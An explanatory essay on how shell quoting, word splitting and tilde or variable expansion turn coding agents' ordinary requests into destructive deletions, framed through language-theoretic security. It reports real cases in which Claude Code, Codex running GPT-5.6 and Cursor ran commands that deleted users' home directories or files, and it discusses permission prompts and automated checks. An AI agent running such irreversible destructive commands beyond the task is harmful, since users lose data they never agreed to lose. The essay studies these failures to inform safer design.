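# How ambiguous command interfaces turn an AI agent's harmless intentions into destructive actions

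## From a request to a change on the disk

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools in a loop and reading the results. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex do much of their work through a shell, a program such as bash, cmd or PowerShell that runs other programs in response to text commands. An agent that can write these commands can use nearly any software on the machine. Several pieces of software interpret the text of a command one after another, each by its own rules, and the last of them changes the disk.

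The programmer Willison (2025) recorded a case from December 2025 in which a coding agent clearing out three project folders also deleted the user's home directory. Such accidents can happen without anyone acting maliciously, when the user asks for something ordinary and the model, as far as anyone can tell, tries to do it. Which stage between the harmless intention and the destructive effect changed the meaning?

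An invented example shows the stages. Ana keeps an atlas project in `/home/ana/atlas`. Its `maps` directory holds her hand-drawn maps, and another directory, `maps cache`, with a space in its name, holds thumbnails that the atlas software can rebuild. Ana tells an agent to "clear the project cache". The agent correctly chooses to delete `maps cache` and writes the command `rm -rf maps cache`. The command deletes Ana's maps and leaves the thumbnails in place.

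| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | What decides the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Ana's request and the conversation so far | A tool call containing the command | The model's reading of the request |
| Harness | The tool call | The bare command string, delivered to a shell | The harness's code and settings |
| Shell | The string | A list of four separate strings | The shell's grammar |
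| `rm` | The four strings | Requests to remove `maps` and `cache` | The program's options |
| Operating system | Each path | A directory to remove, or an error | The current directory, links and permissions |

### The model and the harness

Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "the model never runs anything on its own." The model produces a tool call, which is output that names a tool and gives its arguments. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, reads the call, runs it and sends the whole conversation back to the model with the result at the end. This repeats until the model answers without a tool call.

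The model has only the information that the harness puts into the conversation. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) explains that Codex starts by supplying instructions, tool definitions, a description of the permissions, and a short message about the local environment, which gives the current working directory and the user's shell. That message does not list the files in the directory, so the agent has to list them with a tool to find out that `maps` and `maps cache` are both there.

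In Anthropic's *Bash tool*, a shell command travels as a single string with the label `command`:

`{"command": "rm -rf maps cache"}`

The notation is JSON, a text format for labelled values. Its quotation marks are easy to misread. They seem to hold the phrase together, but they belong to JSON, and the harness strips them when it parses the call. The shell never sees them. To protect the space in the directory name, the model has to write a second pair inside the first, with backslashes to mark the inner pair as part of the text:

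`{"command": "rm -rf \"maps cache\""}`

The harness's developer decides what happens next. Anthropic's sample code keeps one bash process open, writes each command to it through a pipe and collects the output. The model chooses the command, and the application is responsible for the shell process, the time limit and any safety checks.

The harness also determines the state in which a command runs, including the working directory and the environment variables, which are named values, such as `HOME`, that a program inherits and a command can refer to. In the sample code, both persist from one command to the next. According to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, Claude Code instead runs each command in a separate process. A change of directory carries over as long as it stays inside the project or another approved directory, but a variable that one command sets is gone by the next. The same two commands,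 in the same order, can therefore do different things under two harnesses that Anthropic documents.

### The shell

The string has now reached the shell, where Ana's request goes wrong. The Open Group's *Shell Command Language* (2024), the part of the POSIX standard that describes how a Unix shell reads its input, specifies the order of the steps. The shell first breaks the line into words and operators, then groups these into commands. Next, in a step called expansion, it replaces certain symbols with other text. A `~` at the start of a word becomes the value of `HOME`, `$NAME` becomes the value of that variable, and `*` becomes a list of matching file names. Ana's command contains none of these, so its words pass through unchanged. The shell then starts the program.

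The damage comes from the first step. Under the standard's rules, the shell discards a space outside quotation marks and ends the current word there, but keeps a space inside quotation marks as an ordinary character.

What the shell passes on is the argument vector, the list of separate strings that a program receives when it starts. The Linux Programmer's Manual's *execve* page, which documents how Linux starts a program, includes a toy program that prints its own argument vector, one string to a line. Printed that way, the vector for the command as the agent wrote it is:

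```
argv[0]: rm
argv[1]: -rf
argv[2]: maps
argv[3]: cache
```

With quotation marks, as in `rm -rf "maps cache"`, it is:

```
argv[0]: rm
argv[1]: -rf
argv[2]: maps cache
```

The first string is by convention the name of the program. The shell removes quotation marks as its last step before running the command, so the second list does not contain them either. Nothing in the first list shows that `maps` and `cache` together named one thing. The program cannot rejoin them, because two directories called `maps` and `cache` would have produced the same list.

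The shell split the line where the standard requires, so it would be odd to call this a malfunction. The model intended one name but wrote a string that the shell parses as two. Someone reading the command as English would take "maps cache" as a single noun phrase and might well approve it.

### The program and the operating system

The program `rm` removes the files whose names it receives. Its manual page, *rm(1)* (Rubin, MacKenzie, Stallman and colleagues, 2026), explains the two options in Ana's command. By default `rm` does not remove directories, but `-r` makes it remove a directory and everything inside. The agent had good reason to include `-r`, because the cache is a directory. The `-f` option makes `rm` ignore files that do not exist and never ask for confirmation.

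In Ana's folder, `rm` finds `maps` and deletes all of it. It then looks for `cache`, finds nothing by that name, and prints no error because of `-f`. Without `-f`, an error message about the missing `cache` would have appeared, and an attentive agent could have worked out from it that the name had been split, but only after the maps had been deleted.

To act on `maps`, `rm` has to send a request to the operating system, which must first work out what the name refers to. A path is text that names a file or directory. *path_resolution(7)* (2026), a page of the Linux manual, describes how the system resolves one. If the path begins with `/`, the lookup starts from the root of the file system. Otherwise, it starts from the current working directory, which a process inherits from the process that launched it. The system then looks up each part of the path in turn. If a part is a symbolic link,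 a directory entry that points to another path, the lookup generally continues from the link's target, although for the last part of the path this depends on the operation. In Ana's case, `maps` resolves to `/home/ana/atlas/maps`. If the shell had been in another directory, the same four strings would have targeted a different folder, or none.

The system also checks permissions by comparing the user and group IDs of the process with those of the file. When Ana starts a harness in the ordinary way, it runs under Ana's user ID, and so do the shell and `rm`. The check therefore allows them to delete anything Ana could delete by hand, including the maps.

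### Why deletion is unforgiving

Desktop users can restore a folder they moved to the trash by mistake, but Red Hat points out that the Linux terminal traditionally has no trash and no "undelete" command. Microsoft warns on its `del` page that files deleted with this Windows command cannot be retrieved. The command also has options to delete files in subdirectories, force the deletion of read-only files and skip confirmation.

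Linux Journal's *When Disaster Strikes* explains that `rm` returns a deleted file's blocks to the pool of free space, where the contents stay intact until another file overwrites them. That might take years or happen almost immediately, so the article's first advice is to unmount the file system to prevent further writes. An agent that believes it has succeeded instead carries on with the job, installing packages and writing build files to the same disk, where they may overwrite the deleted data.

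The agent also has every reason to believe that it has succeeded. `rm` reports what it removes only if the command includes the `-v` option. Otherwise it prints nothing after a successful deletion, and in Ana's case it prints nothing after the wrong deletion either. The harness returns an empty result both times, so the agent can't notice and correct the mistake unless it lists the directory afterwards and compares.

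`rm` has some protections. By default it refuses to remove `/`, the root of the file system, but this does not protect a folder of maps. The option `-I` asks once before any recursive removal, and *rm(1)* describes it as "giving protection against most mistakes". However, someone has to answer the prompt, and the shell session in Anthropic's sample code cannot run commands that wait for input.

### How an agent differs from a person at the keyboard

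People have made the same mistake with spaces since long before agents existed. But a person at a terminal often has the folder open in another window, and can press Tab to have the shell fill in a file name with the space already protected. Most importantly, Ana knows what `maps` is, while an agent knows only what is in its conversation.

An agent also works faster and for longer without anyone looking. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, the stretch between a user's message and the final reply. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, but turns at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. By August 2026, Anthropic was describing models that users leave running for hours on large tasks.

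Few of an agent's actions are dangerous. Anthropic had a model classify a sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public interface, using the calls and their context, and 0.8% of them, about 8,000, appeared irreversible. The model would probably have missed a command like Ana's, which looks like routine tidying, so the 0.8% may be an undercount.

Many harnesses can show the user each command and wait for approval before the shell runs it, but users tire of this. The same study found that new Claude Code users let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that the share rose above 40% among users with 750 sessions of experience. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the prompts they see, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks switched off.

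Most of those approvals are probably right, because most commands are harmless. To find out how much people notice, Anthropic had a research vendor run a coding study with 1,053 paid testers and replace one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 143 of these, or 13.6%. They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published these figures to support replacing the prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands and is now the default on most of its plans. The testers were also working in a test environment, and people may take more care with their own files. On the other hand, the study's commands were meant to look dangerous, and `rm -rf maps cache` doesn't. To see anything wrong with it, a reviewer would have to know that a directory called `maps` exists and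 remember how shells treat spaces.

These conditions have occurred together in practice. In July 2026, Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, quoted by Willison (2026), reported a handful of cases in which GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted users' files. Most commonly, Codex was running with full access, without a sandbox or automatic review. The model tried to define a temporary directory by changing `HOME`, the variable that normally holds the location of the user's home directory. It then deleted the actual home directory. Sottiaux called this "an honest mistake", which does not specify whether the model wrote the wrong name or wrote the right one and the shell substituted its old value.

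## What ambiguity means in language-theoretic security

If GPT-5.6 wrote the wrong variable name, its command had one clear but wrong meaning. If it wrote the right name and the shell filled in an old value, the command was fine, but the machine was in an unexpected state. People use "ambiguity" for both problems and for others. The remedies differ, so the definitions have to be exact.

### Four kinds of ambiguity

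In the textbook sense, ambiguity belongs to a grammar. A grammar is a set of rules for building the valid strings of a language, and a parse tree shows how the rules fit together to build one particular string. A grammar is ambiguous if at least one string has two different parse trees. Here is a grammar for an imaginary deletion tool, with a vertical bar between alternatives:

```
command → "delete" set
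set     → set "except" set | "old" | "drafts" | "signed"
```

The string `delete old except drafts except signed` has two parse trees. If the tool groups from the left, as `(old except drafts) except signed`, it keeps every signed file. If it groups from the right, as `old except (drafts except signed)`, it keeps only unsigned drafts, so an old signed contract is deleted. The designer can remove the ambiguity by allowing only a single word after "except", which forces the left grouping without changing which strings are valid.

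A parser differential needs two parsers. Each gives the string a single structure, but the structures differ. Suppose a tool call contains the same label twice:

`{"dir": "thumbnails", "dir": "maps"}`

Ali and Smith point out in *A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns* that the JSON standard advises against duplicate labels but does not forbid them. It also does not specify which value counts. If a deletion command used the same label twice, first for "thumbnails" and then for "maps", an approval screen that keeps the first value would show "thumbnails", while a deletion tool that keeps the last would remove the maps.

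A command is context-dependent when its effect depends on the state of the machine, which is outside the command string. This can occur with only one parser and one parse tree. For example, `rm -rf maps` has the same structure in every directory but deletes a different folder in each. The similar term "context-sensitive" describes a grammar in which one part of a string governs the structure of another part, such as a number stating how many of the following characters belong to the message.

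A vague request has no formal grammar. If Ana asks an agent to "delete the old maps", she hasn't said how old. The agent can write a flawless command that deletes maps more than one year old when Ana meant more than ten. *The Robustness Principle Reconsidered* (Allman, 2011) observes that people easily handle the ambiguities of ordinary language in daily life, but that these ambiguities cause problems in technical specifications.

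Ana's actual accident is closest to a parser differential, though it fits none of these categories perfectly. The shell's grammar gives `rm -rf maps cache` exactly one structure, the directory was the right one, and the request was clear enough, but the structure the model intended differed from the one the shell built. One of the two "parsers" is therefore a language model, and nobody can print its parse tree to compare it with the shell's.

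### Inputs as a language

Language-theoretic security, or LangSec, is a school of computer security that grew out of work by Len Sassaman, Meredith Patterson and Sergey Bratus. Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011), in *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory*, describe communication between programs in a way that suits Ana's case well. A sender has a message *M* and encodes it as a string *E(M)*. The receiver decodes the string and gets *D(E(M))*. When

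*D(E(M)) ≠ M*,

the receiver may do something that the sender did not anticipate. For Ana, *M* was an instruction to remove one directory and *D(E(M))* was an instruction to remove two.

Language-theoretic security treats the inputs a program accepts as a language, even if no one has written down its grammar. The code that handles input is a recogniser for that language. It should accept only valid strings, which makes it sound, and accept all of them, which makes it complete.

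A recogniser may be too weak for its language. Checking that brackets nest properly to any depth requires memory that can grow, but a classical regular expression, the usual tool for quick input checks, has a fixed amount. Some earlier researchers used checkers with fixed memory to vet database queries, and one group argued that nested constructions did not occur in practice. Sassaman and colleagues examined the grammar of the PostgreSQL database and found four places where they occur.

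Problems also arise when two recognisers interpret the same input differently. The founding example involves the certificates that prove a website's identity. *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity*, a shorter article by Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues from the same year, describes how software handled certificates that listed several names. The OpenSSL library returned only the first name, while Internet Explorer and Firefox also accepted later ones. An authority could therefore approve a certificate for a harmless site without knowing that browsers would also accept it for a bank. The article concludes that a system whose valid inputs are not simple to parse "cannot in practice be made secure".

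### When can a program compare two parsers?

That conclusion rests on mathematics. The Chomsky hierarchy ranks classes of languages by the power of the machine needed to recognise them. In the table, each class includes the ones above it. A stack is a memory in which the machine can reach only the top item. "Decidable" means that some program gives the right answer in every case.

| Class | Example | Machine | Is a string valid? | Do two grammars generate the same language? |
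|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | Words separated by spaces | Fixed memory | Decidable | Decidable |
| Deterministic context-free | Nested brackets | One stack, never a choice of moves | Decidable | Decidable |
| Context-free | Even-length palindromes, such as `abba` | One stack, with guessing | Decidable | Undecidable |
| Context-sensitive | A number, then that many characters | Memory in proportion to the input | Decidable | Undecidable |
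| Recursively enumerable | Programs that eventually halt | Turing machine | Undecidable | Undecidable |

The last column matters most for parser differentials. The jump in the third row looks odd at first because it isn't obvious why guessing should make two grammars impossible to compare.

For any program *P*, the standard proof uses a context-free grammar *G* that generates every string except a complete, correct log of *P* running until it halts. Such a grammar exists because a machine with a stack can detect a false log by guessing where the error is and comparing the two neighbouring steps, provided the log records every second step backwards. *G* generates all strings exactly when *P* never halts, because only then is there no correct log to leave out. A program that could always tell whether *G* is equivalent to the trivial grammar for "all strings" could therefore tell whether any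 program halts, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that.

A deterministic machine cannot guess, so this proof fails for deterministic grammars. Géraud Sénizergues found a method for deciding whether two such grammars are equivalent, a result that Ali and Smith date to 1997. The method mainly shows that the problem can be solved in principle. Momot, Bratus and colleagues call it "hardly practical for software developers" in *The Seven Turrets of Babel*, a 2016 catalogue of input-handling errors.

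Both founding papers mistakenly treat "unambiguous" and "deterministic" as the same property. Even-length palindromes have an unambiguous grammar, but a machine reading from left to right can't detect when it has reached the middle, so it has to guess. An interface designer who removes every ambiguity may still end up with a language that isn't deterministic, which Sénizergues's result doesn't cover.

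Someone who puts a safety filter in front of a program wants to know whether the set of safe inputs contains everything the filter accepts. Sassaman and colleagues note that this containment problem is undecidable even for deterministic grammars. It is decidable for regular languages, which is a good reason to keep a filter's language very simple.

The third works in the other direction. The undecidability result is about whether two grammars generate the same strings, whereas a parser differential is about whether two parsers build the same tree. Ali and Smith found a 1968 result showing that this stricter equivalence is decidable for all context-free grammars. The method adds a pair of brackets around whatever each rule produces, so that the string shows its own tree. The bracketed grammars are deterministic, and a program can compare them.

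A designer might object to relying heavily on this test. Two programs could both use the deletion tool's ambiguous grammar and pass, since any grammar is equivalent to itself, even if one grouped from the left and the other from the right. Real parsers also seldom come with a grammar to compare. Ali and Smith found a parser that searched its input for a keyword with the command-line tool `grep`.

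LangSec researchers therefore recommend keeping input languages regular where possible and deterministic context-free at most. They also recommend writing the grammar down and generating the recogniser from it instead of coding it by hand. Momot and colleagues restate this advice for programmers who have never studied formal languages, saying that if the validity of one element depends on another, the first should sit inside the second. Sassaman and colleagues considered JSON close to ideal for exchanging nested data, although duplicate labels can make its meaning ambiguous even though its syntax is simple.

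### Scattered checks and liberal readers

Few programs have a separate recogniser. Most mix checks on the input with the code that acts on it, a pattern that Bratus and Patterson (2012) named the "shotgun parser" in *Shotgun parsers in the cross-hairs*. The name compares the scattered checks to shotgun pellets, any of which might hit whatever is wrong with the input. When a late check fails, the program has already acted on the earlier part of the input.

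Ana's `rm` deleted `maps` before it looked for `cache`. A tool that first looked up every name, and rejected the whole command if one was missing, would have saved the maps. This check goes beyond parsing because it reads the disk as well as the text, but it follows the same principle of finishing the checks before starting the work.

Momot and colleagues tried to measure how much such habits matter. Of 47 security flaws reported in OpenSSL between January 2015 and June 2016, they judged that better input handling would have prevented 35. They attributed 13 mainly to shotgun parsing and 11 to processing invalid input. However, they were assessing their own theory, and the categories leave room for interpretation. They traced none of the 47 flaws to a language more complex than deterministic context-free, although most of the theory's mathematics concerns that boundary.

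In 1981 Jon Postel, who edited many early internet standards, advised programmers to be conservative in what they send and liberal in what they accept, which meant processing some input even when it is invalid. This robustness principle helped independently written programs communicate when specifications were incomplete. Allman points out that it dates from an internet "of cooperators". Even among cooperators, it lets faulty programs stay in use as long as other programs tolerate their faults, and nobody notices the faults until the standard changes.

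Sassaman, Patterson and Bratus (2012), in *A Patch for Postel's Robustness Principle*, propose the replacement "Be definite about what you accept." Allman instead recommends moderation, because a reader that rejects everything unfamiliar makes a protocol almost impossible to extend.

The Internet Architecture Board, which oversees the development of internet standards, has since moved towards strictness. Its consensus document, *Maintaining Robust Protocols* (Thomson and Schinazi, 2023), keeps the parts of the principle that protect against software defects and attacks. It no longer considers tolerance of unexpected input best practice in all scenarios, and it notes that some readings of the principle went as far as acting on the sender's inferred intent. It does see a case for flexibility where people type the input themselves, as with web pages. An agent falls between the two cases because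 it writes in languages designed for people but can read an error message and try again in seconds, so strictness is much less of a burden for it than for a person.

The `-f` in Ana's command, which hid the error about the missing `cache`, is a small dose of liberality.

### What causes parser differentials

Ali and Smith traced 18 known differentials to their causes. Sorted by the heading under which each appears, they look like this:

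| Cause | Examples |
|---|---|
| Duplicate labels or fields, with no agreed winner | 4 |
| A person reads the display differently from the computer | 4 |
| Programming errors | 3 |
| Disagreement about where a field ends | 3 |
| One format carried inside another | 1 |
| Different rules for tidying up an address | 1 |
| One program ignores an instruction that the other obeys | 1 |
| Unclear or competing specifications | 1 |

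The numbers do not measure how common each cause is, because the authors picked examples to illustrate the categories and several belong in more than one. The examples do show that the causes vary. In the case of the ignored instruction, which affected the code-hosting service GitLab, both programs could build the same parse tree and still treat the request differently, so comparing trees would not have found the problem. Ali and Smith conclude that grammars need to carry information about meaning as well as structure.

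The cases with a human reader are the most similar to an approval prompt. In one, the name of an attached file was worded to blend into the surrounding warning, so users could mistake it for the PDF viewer's own statement that the file was safe. That was a deliberate trick, whereas `rm -rf maps cache` misleads an English reader by accident.

Differentials are also hard to find by testing. In *Interview with Sergey Bratus* (Farrow, 2020), Bratus said there was not yet an effective way to hunt for them with automatically generated inputs. A later thesis, *Applications of Language-Theoretic Security Towards System Security*, includes a new method of this kind. Ali, Anantharaman and colleagues (2021) report in *What We Have Here Is Failure to Validate* that, to their knowledge, developers had not widely adopted language-theoretic security, and that nobody had studied how usable its tools are.

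### Does the theory carry over to agents?

LangSec is a theory of programs that read hostile input. An agent writes its input in good faith. The argument for applying the theory anyway has four premises:

1. An agent acts by writing strings in formal languages, which the harness, the shell and other programs then recognise. This is simply how tool calls work.
2. When the last reader builds a different structure from the one the agent meant, the effect can be destructive. Ana's case is an example, although many such mismatches end in nothing worse than an error message.
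3. These mismatches arise without an attacker.
4. Smaller and more definite languages produce fewer of them.

If all four hold, designers should give agents smaller and more definite languages to write in.

The field's founders support the claim that no attacker is needed. Sassaman and colleagues quote a 1989 internet standard that tells programmers to assume that the network is full of malevolent senders, but adds that the most serious problems came from unforeseen mechanisms and improbable events: "mere human malice would never have taken so devious a course". They also argue that a program should trust data because it has recognised it, never merely because of who sent it. Momot and colleagues warn that input from a trusted source can become harmful when another program interprets it.

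Whether a flaw is serious depends partly on whether the command's writer is acting in good faith. An attacker will search for a string that two parsers interpret differently, and needs only one. An honest writer would hit such a string only by accident, so the risk depends on how often ordinary commands contain one. If, hypothetically, one command in 100,000 did, a person typing 50 commands a day would hit one about every five and a half years. A thousand agents each running 1,000 commands a day would hit about ten a day.

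For the same reason, the claim about smaller languages needs rewording. The hierarchy measures how hard a language is for a machine to recognise, not how easy it is to write correctly. Full shell scripts are much harder to parse, but splitting a line at unquoted spaces is a regular rule, from the bottom of the hierarchy, and Ana lost her maps because of it. An honest writer needs a language in which a small slip produces an error instead of a different valid command.

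The theory also offers less on writing output than on reading input. *The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry* (2026) finds far more research on parsing algorithms than on generating text from a grammar. Bratus told Farrow, though, that the code that writes output, the "unparser", matters as much as the code that reads input. The LangSec website lists a tool, McHammerCoder, that generates both from one grammar, so the unparser adds any necessary quoting automatically. An agent that composes a shell command has no unparser, so it has to write the quotation marks itself and may forget them.

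A more damaging objection is that most accidents involve valid text with an unwanted meaning. This is nearly true by definition, since a command that the shell rejects deletes nothing. A perfect recogniser for the shell language would have accepted Ana's command. Sassaman and colleagues explicitly exclude cases in which receivers decode a message correctly but act on it differently, which covers much of context dependence. Ali and colleagues discuss valid input that causes harm, such as a properly formatted wallpaper image that sent Android phones into endless restarts. But those phones mishandled the image, whereas `rm` did what its manual describes.

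Whether an input is valid depends on which language the designer chooses. Sassaman and colleagues describe Dejector, a tool that starts with a set of known-good database queries and reduces the database's grammar to the rules those queries need. A query with any other structure becomes invalid, even though the full database would have accepted it. A cache-clearing tool for Ana could likewise accept only one directory name from a list of caches. `maps` would not be on the list, so no valid input would delete it.

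This makes the conclusion hold for accidents like Ana's and any others that a designer can rule out in advance. It doesn't help with vague requests, because an agent that misjudges which maps are old will delete the wrong ones in any language that lets it delete maps. It also requires someone to know beforehand which deletions are legitimate. That list is short for a cache cleaner, but a general coding agent may have good reason to delete almost anything in a project.

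## Shell text: splitting, quoting and expansion

A cache cleaner can work with a short list of valid inputs, but a general coding agent can usually use the full shell language. Ana lost her maps at the first step, when the shell split the line into words. The shell performs more steps before `rm` starts, and a character or two can change which files the command targets at each one.

### The order of the steps

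Under the standard published by The Open Group, the shell processes the words of a command in this order:

1. It replaces tildes, variables and embedded commands with text.
2. It splits the text that came from variables and embedded commands at spaces, tabs and line breaks, except inside double quotation marks. This step is called field splitting.
3. It replaces patterns such as `*.png` with the names of matching files.
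4. It removes the quotation marks.

Suppose an agent working in Ana's atlas folder has stored the name of the thumbnail directory with `old="maps cache"`. It now wants to delete the images inside:

`rm -rf ~/atlas/$old/*.png`

| After this step | The argument has become |
|---|---|
| Tilde and variable | `/home/ana/atlas/maps cache/*.png` |
| Field splitting | `/home/ana/atlas/maps` and `cache/*.png` |
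| Filename patterns | The same two, because no file matches `cache/*.png` |
| Quote removal | The same two |

Ana loses her maps again. The quotation marks in `old="maps cache"` protected the space only while the shell was storing the value. Putting the whole argument in quotation marks doesn't work either, because they also switch off the tilde and the star. The shell would then pass on the literal text `~/atlas/maps cache/*.png`, which names nothing. The correct command has quotation marks around the variable and nowhere else:

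`rm -rf ~/atlas/"$old"/*.png`

### The tilde

An unquoted tilde at the start of a word stands for the user's home directory, or for another user's, as in `~ben`. Anywhere else it is an ordinary character, and a file or folder can be named `~`. So `rm -rf ~` deletes the user's home directory, while `rm -rf \~` deletes an item named `~` in the current folder.

The coding agent in the December 2025 accident was Claude Code, and it ran this command on a developer's Mac:

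`rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`

According to Docker, which sells software for isolating programs from the rest of a computer, the developer had asked for a clean-up of packages in an old repository. The deletion also erased the Mac's stored passwords, including the credentials Claude Code needed to reach its own servers. The solid-state drive had cleared the freed blocks before anyone tried to recover the data.

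The "one trailing slash" that Docker blames made no difference, because `~` alone would have expanded to the same directory. It is less clear why the model wrote a tilde at all. In the passage Willison quotes, the user showed Claude the log, and Claude answered that the instance had "accidentally included" it. Docker suggests that the model may have taken the request to cover the home directory, or copied a habit from its training data. The repository might also have contained a folder literally named `~`, whose name the model copied from a listing, though neither source mentions such a folder. If there was one, the model picked a reasonable target but wrote its name in a form that the shell expands to the home directory.

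Docker summarises a GitHub report of 28 November 2025 (Claude Code issue 12637) in which the agent had created a directory named `~` by mistake. The agent then tried to remove it with `rm -rf ~`, but the shell expanded `~` to the user's home directory.

Such a directory is easy to create. ShellCheck's *SC2088*, a help page for a widely used program that looks for mistakes in shell scripts, warns that a tilde inside quotation marks does not expand. An agent's file-writing tool may also pass a path directly to the operating system, where the tilde has no special meaning. This leads to a parser differential spread over time, because the agent creates the folder under rules that treat the tilde as an ordinary character and later tries to delete it under rules that expand it.

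People make the same mistake. One programmer wrote a backup script with the path `"~/backups"` in quotation marks, and the script created a folder named `~`. The programmer saw the folder in a listing, typed `rm -rf ~` out of habit, and realised the mistake on pressing Enter. The command deleted the home directory, along with the keys for logging in to the server, and the programmer could make repairs only because a session was still open.

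The programmer knew the rule about tildes, and the model probably did too, since Claude found the fault in the December log when the user asked. But a listing shows the folder's exact name, and typing that name is the right way to delete almost any other folder.

Some tilde deletions are harder to explain. In *Cursor AI Executes Destructive Command ('rm -rf ~') During Development Session*, fegome90-cmd reported losing personal documents in August 2025 while the coding agent Cursor was troubleshooting. The user had no backups and could say only that the command seemed to have come from the AI.

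The harness and the shell can also handle tildes differently. *Feature Request(antigravity-cli & antigravity 2)*, a post on Google's developer forum, requests support for `~/` in the permission rules of Google's Antigravity agent. If the harness stores the tilde as plain text, a rule that allows writing to `~/.cargo` never matches, because the real path starts with a directory such as `/home/ana`. In this example the mismatch only withholds a permission, but in a rule that forbids an action it would be dangerous, because the rule would fail to block that action.

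### Variables that turn out empty

The shell normally replaces a variable that has no value with nothing, and reports no error. Suppose Ana sorts her maps into folders by year. If `year` is 1998, `rm -rf "maps/$year"` deletes one folder. If the variable name is missing a letter, `rm -rf "maps/$yer"` becomes `rm -rf maps/` and deletes every folder. Both commands are quoted correctly, so quoting does not prevent this mistake. Writing `"maps/${year:?}"` is safer because the shell prints an error instead of running the command if the variable is unset or empty.

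An empty variable was behind the best-known accident of this kind, which struck Linux users of the games platform Steam in January 2015. These are the two lines that mattered:

```
STEAMROOT="$(cd "${0%/*}" && echo $PWD)"
rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*
```

The first line is meant to find where Steam is installed. `$0` holds the path used to start the script, and `${0%/*}` removes the last slash and everything after it, so `/opt/steam/steam.sh` becomes `/opt/steam`. The shell runs the commands inside `$( )`, which change to that directory and print its full path, and assigns the output to `STEAMROOT`.

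*From Ahead-of- to Just-in-Time and Back Again* (Lazarek, Jung and colleagues, 2025) explains how this goes wrong if the user starts the script as `steam.sh`. That name has no slash to cut at, so the script tries to change to a directory called `steam.sh`, which fails because `steam.sh` is a file. The `&&` runs the next command only if the previous one succeeded, so the script prints no path and `STEAMROOT` is empty. The last line then becomes `rm -rf /*`.

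By default, `rm` refuses to delete `/`, but that would not have helped here. The shell replaces `/*` with a list of everything directly under the root, such as `/bin` and `/home`, and `/` itself is not on the list.

Accounts of what triggered the Steam bug vary. bit-tech's *Steam for Linux hit by file-deletion bug* describes a reset option that ran when Steam's data directory was missing. PC Gamer's *Valve investigating scary sounding Steam bug on Linux* quotes a user who had moved the Steam folder and lost every file they owned, including the backups on a 3-terabyte external drive. File permissions protected the operating system but not the user's own data.

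Someone at Valve, the company behind Steam, evidently had doubts about the deletion. GamingOnLinux's *Steam has a rather silly bug and it can remove your files* (2015) shows the comment "Scary!" just above the deletion command.

### Spaces, typed and substituted

A space can split a name at two different moments. If the author types it, the shell splits the line before doing anything else, as happened to Ana. In May 2011 the installer for Bumblebee, a program for Linux laptops with Nvidia graphics chips, contained this line:

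`rm -rf /usr /lib/nvidia-current/xorg/xorg`

The author meant to give one path, beginning `/usr/lib`, but the shell passed two to the command. The first was `/usr`, where Linux keeps most of its programs. In Martin (2011), in *nvidia/nvidia systems*, the developer apologises to users, one of whom had lost the `/usr` directory. That user was experimenting on a test partition.

A space can also arrive inside a variable, and then the author may never see it. The installer for Apple's iTunes 2.0, released in the autumn of 2001, deleted any older copy of the program first. Benson (2001), in *Has a Debian developer ever unintentionally wiped out user files like Apple?*, replied to a message that quoted the faulty line, shown here without its ending, which hid error messages:

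`rm -rf $2Applications/iTunes.app`

`$2` stood for the location of the user's disk. 512 Pixels' *The Terrible Tale of iTunes 2* singles out disk names that begin with a space, which some Mac users had chosen. Mac OS X attaches disks under `/Volumes`, so a disk called " Music" would have the location `/Volumes/ Music/`. Field splitting turns the argument into these two strings:

```
/Volumes/
Music/Applications/iTunes.app
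```

The command now targets the folder that gives access to all the Mac's attached disks. Bumblebee's line was wrong on every computer, so a single test run would have exposed it. Apple's line failed only on disks whose names contained a space, so a developer with a disk called "Macintosh" could have tested it repeatedly without finding the bug.

Spinellis (2001), in *Risks of the space character in Unix filenames*, traced the problem to an earlier period, when Unix users kept file names short and programmers rarely needed to protect spaces. He found an unprotected variable in a classic Unix textbook, in a loop that compares files with `diff`. He also counted uses of one suspicious pattern, `$*`, and found 43 in the NetBSD source code and 49 in the scripts of a Linux distribution, though some of these may not have been faults.

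In the textbook's loop, a file name containing a space leads to an error message because `diff` compares two files and rejects extra names. `rm` accepts any number of names, so it treats the parts of a split name as separate files and can delete other files that happen to have those names.

Field splitting also varies between shells. A message in the same Debian thread shows that bash splits the value of an unquoted variable, while zsh keeps it whole. In the atlas folder, with `old="maps cache"`, the command `rm -rf $old` removes only the thumbnails under zsh but deletes the maps under bash. Macs now open zsh by default, while many scripts specify bash, so a line tested at the prompt can still fail in a script. A model trained on commands for both shells needs information about which one will run its command.

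### Patterns and leftover quotation marks

A stray space can also change what a pattern matches. `rm -rf *.tmp` deletes the files whose names end in `.tmp`, but `rm -rf * .tmp` deletes everything in the folder except hidden files, and then tries to delete a file called `.tmp`.

On the other hand, the shell doesn't split the filenames that a pattern matches, because it finishes field splitting before it looks for matching files. In Ana's folder, `rm -rf *cache` would have passed `maps cache` to `rm` as a single string and removed the thumbnails, so it would have been the better command there even though it looks more reckless.

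The last step, quote removal, applies only to quotation marks in the original command. An author who knows that spaces need quoting may put quotation marks inside the variable's value, as in `old='"maps cache"'`. The shell treats these inner marks as ordinary characters when it inserts the value, so it still splits the value at the space and passes `rm` two arguments, `"maps` and `cache"`. Ana has no files with those names, so `rm` deletes nothing. Because of the `-f`, the agent gets no error message and may report that it has cleared the cache.

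### One shell inside another

A command can also pass through two shells. On Windows, agents sometimes write a PowerShell command that contains a command for cmd, an older shell with different rules for quotation marks.

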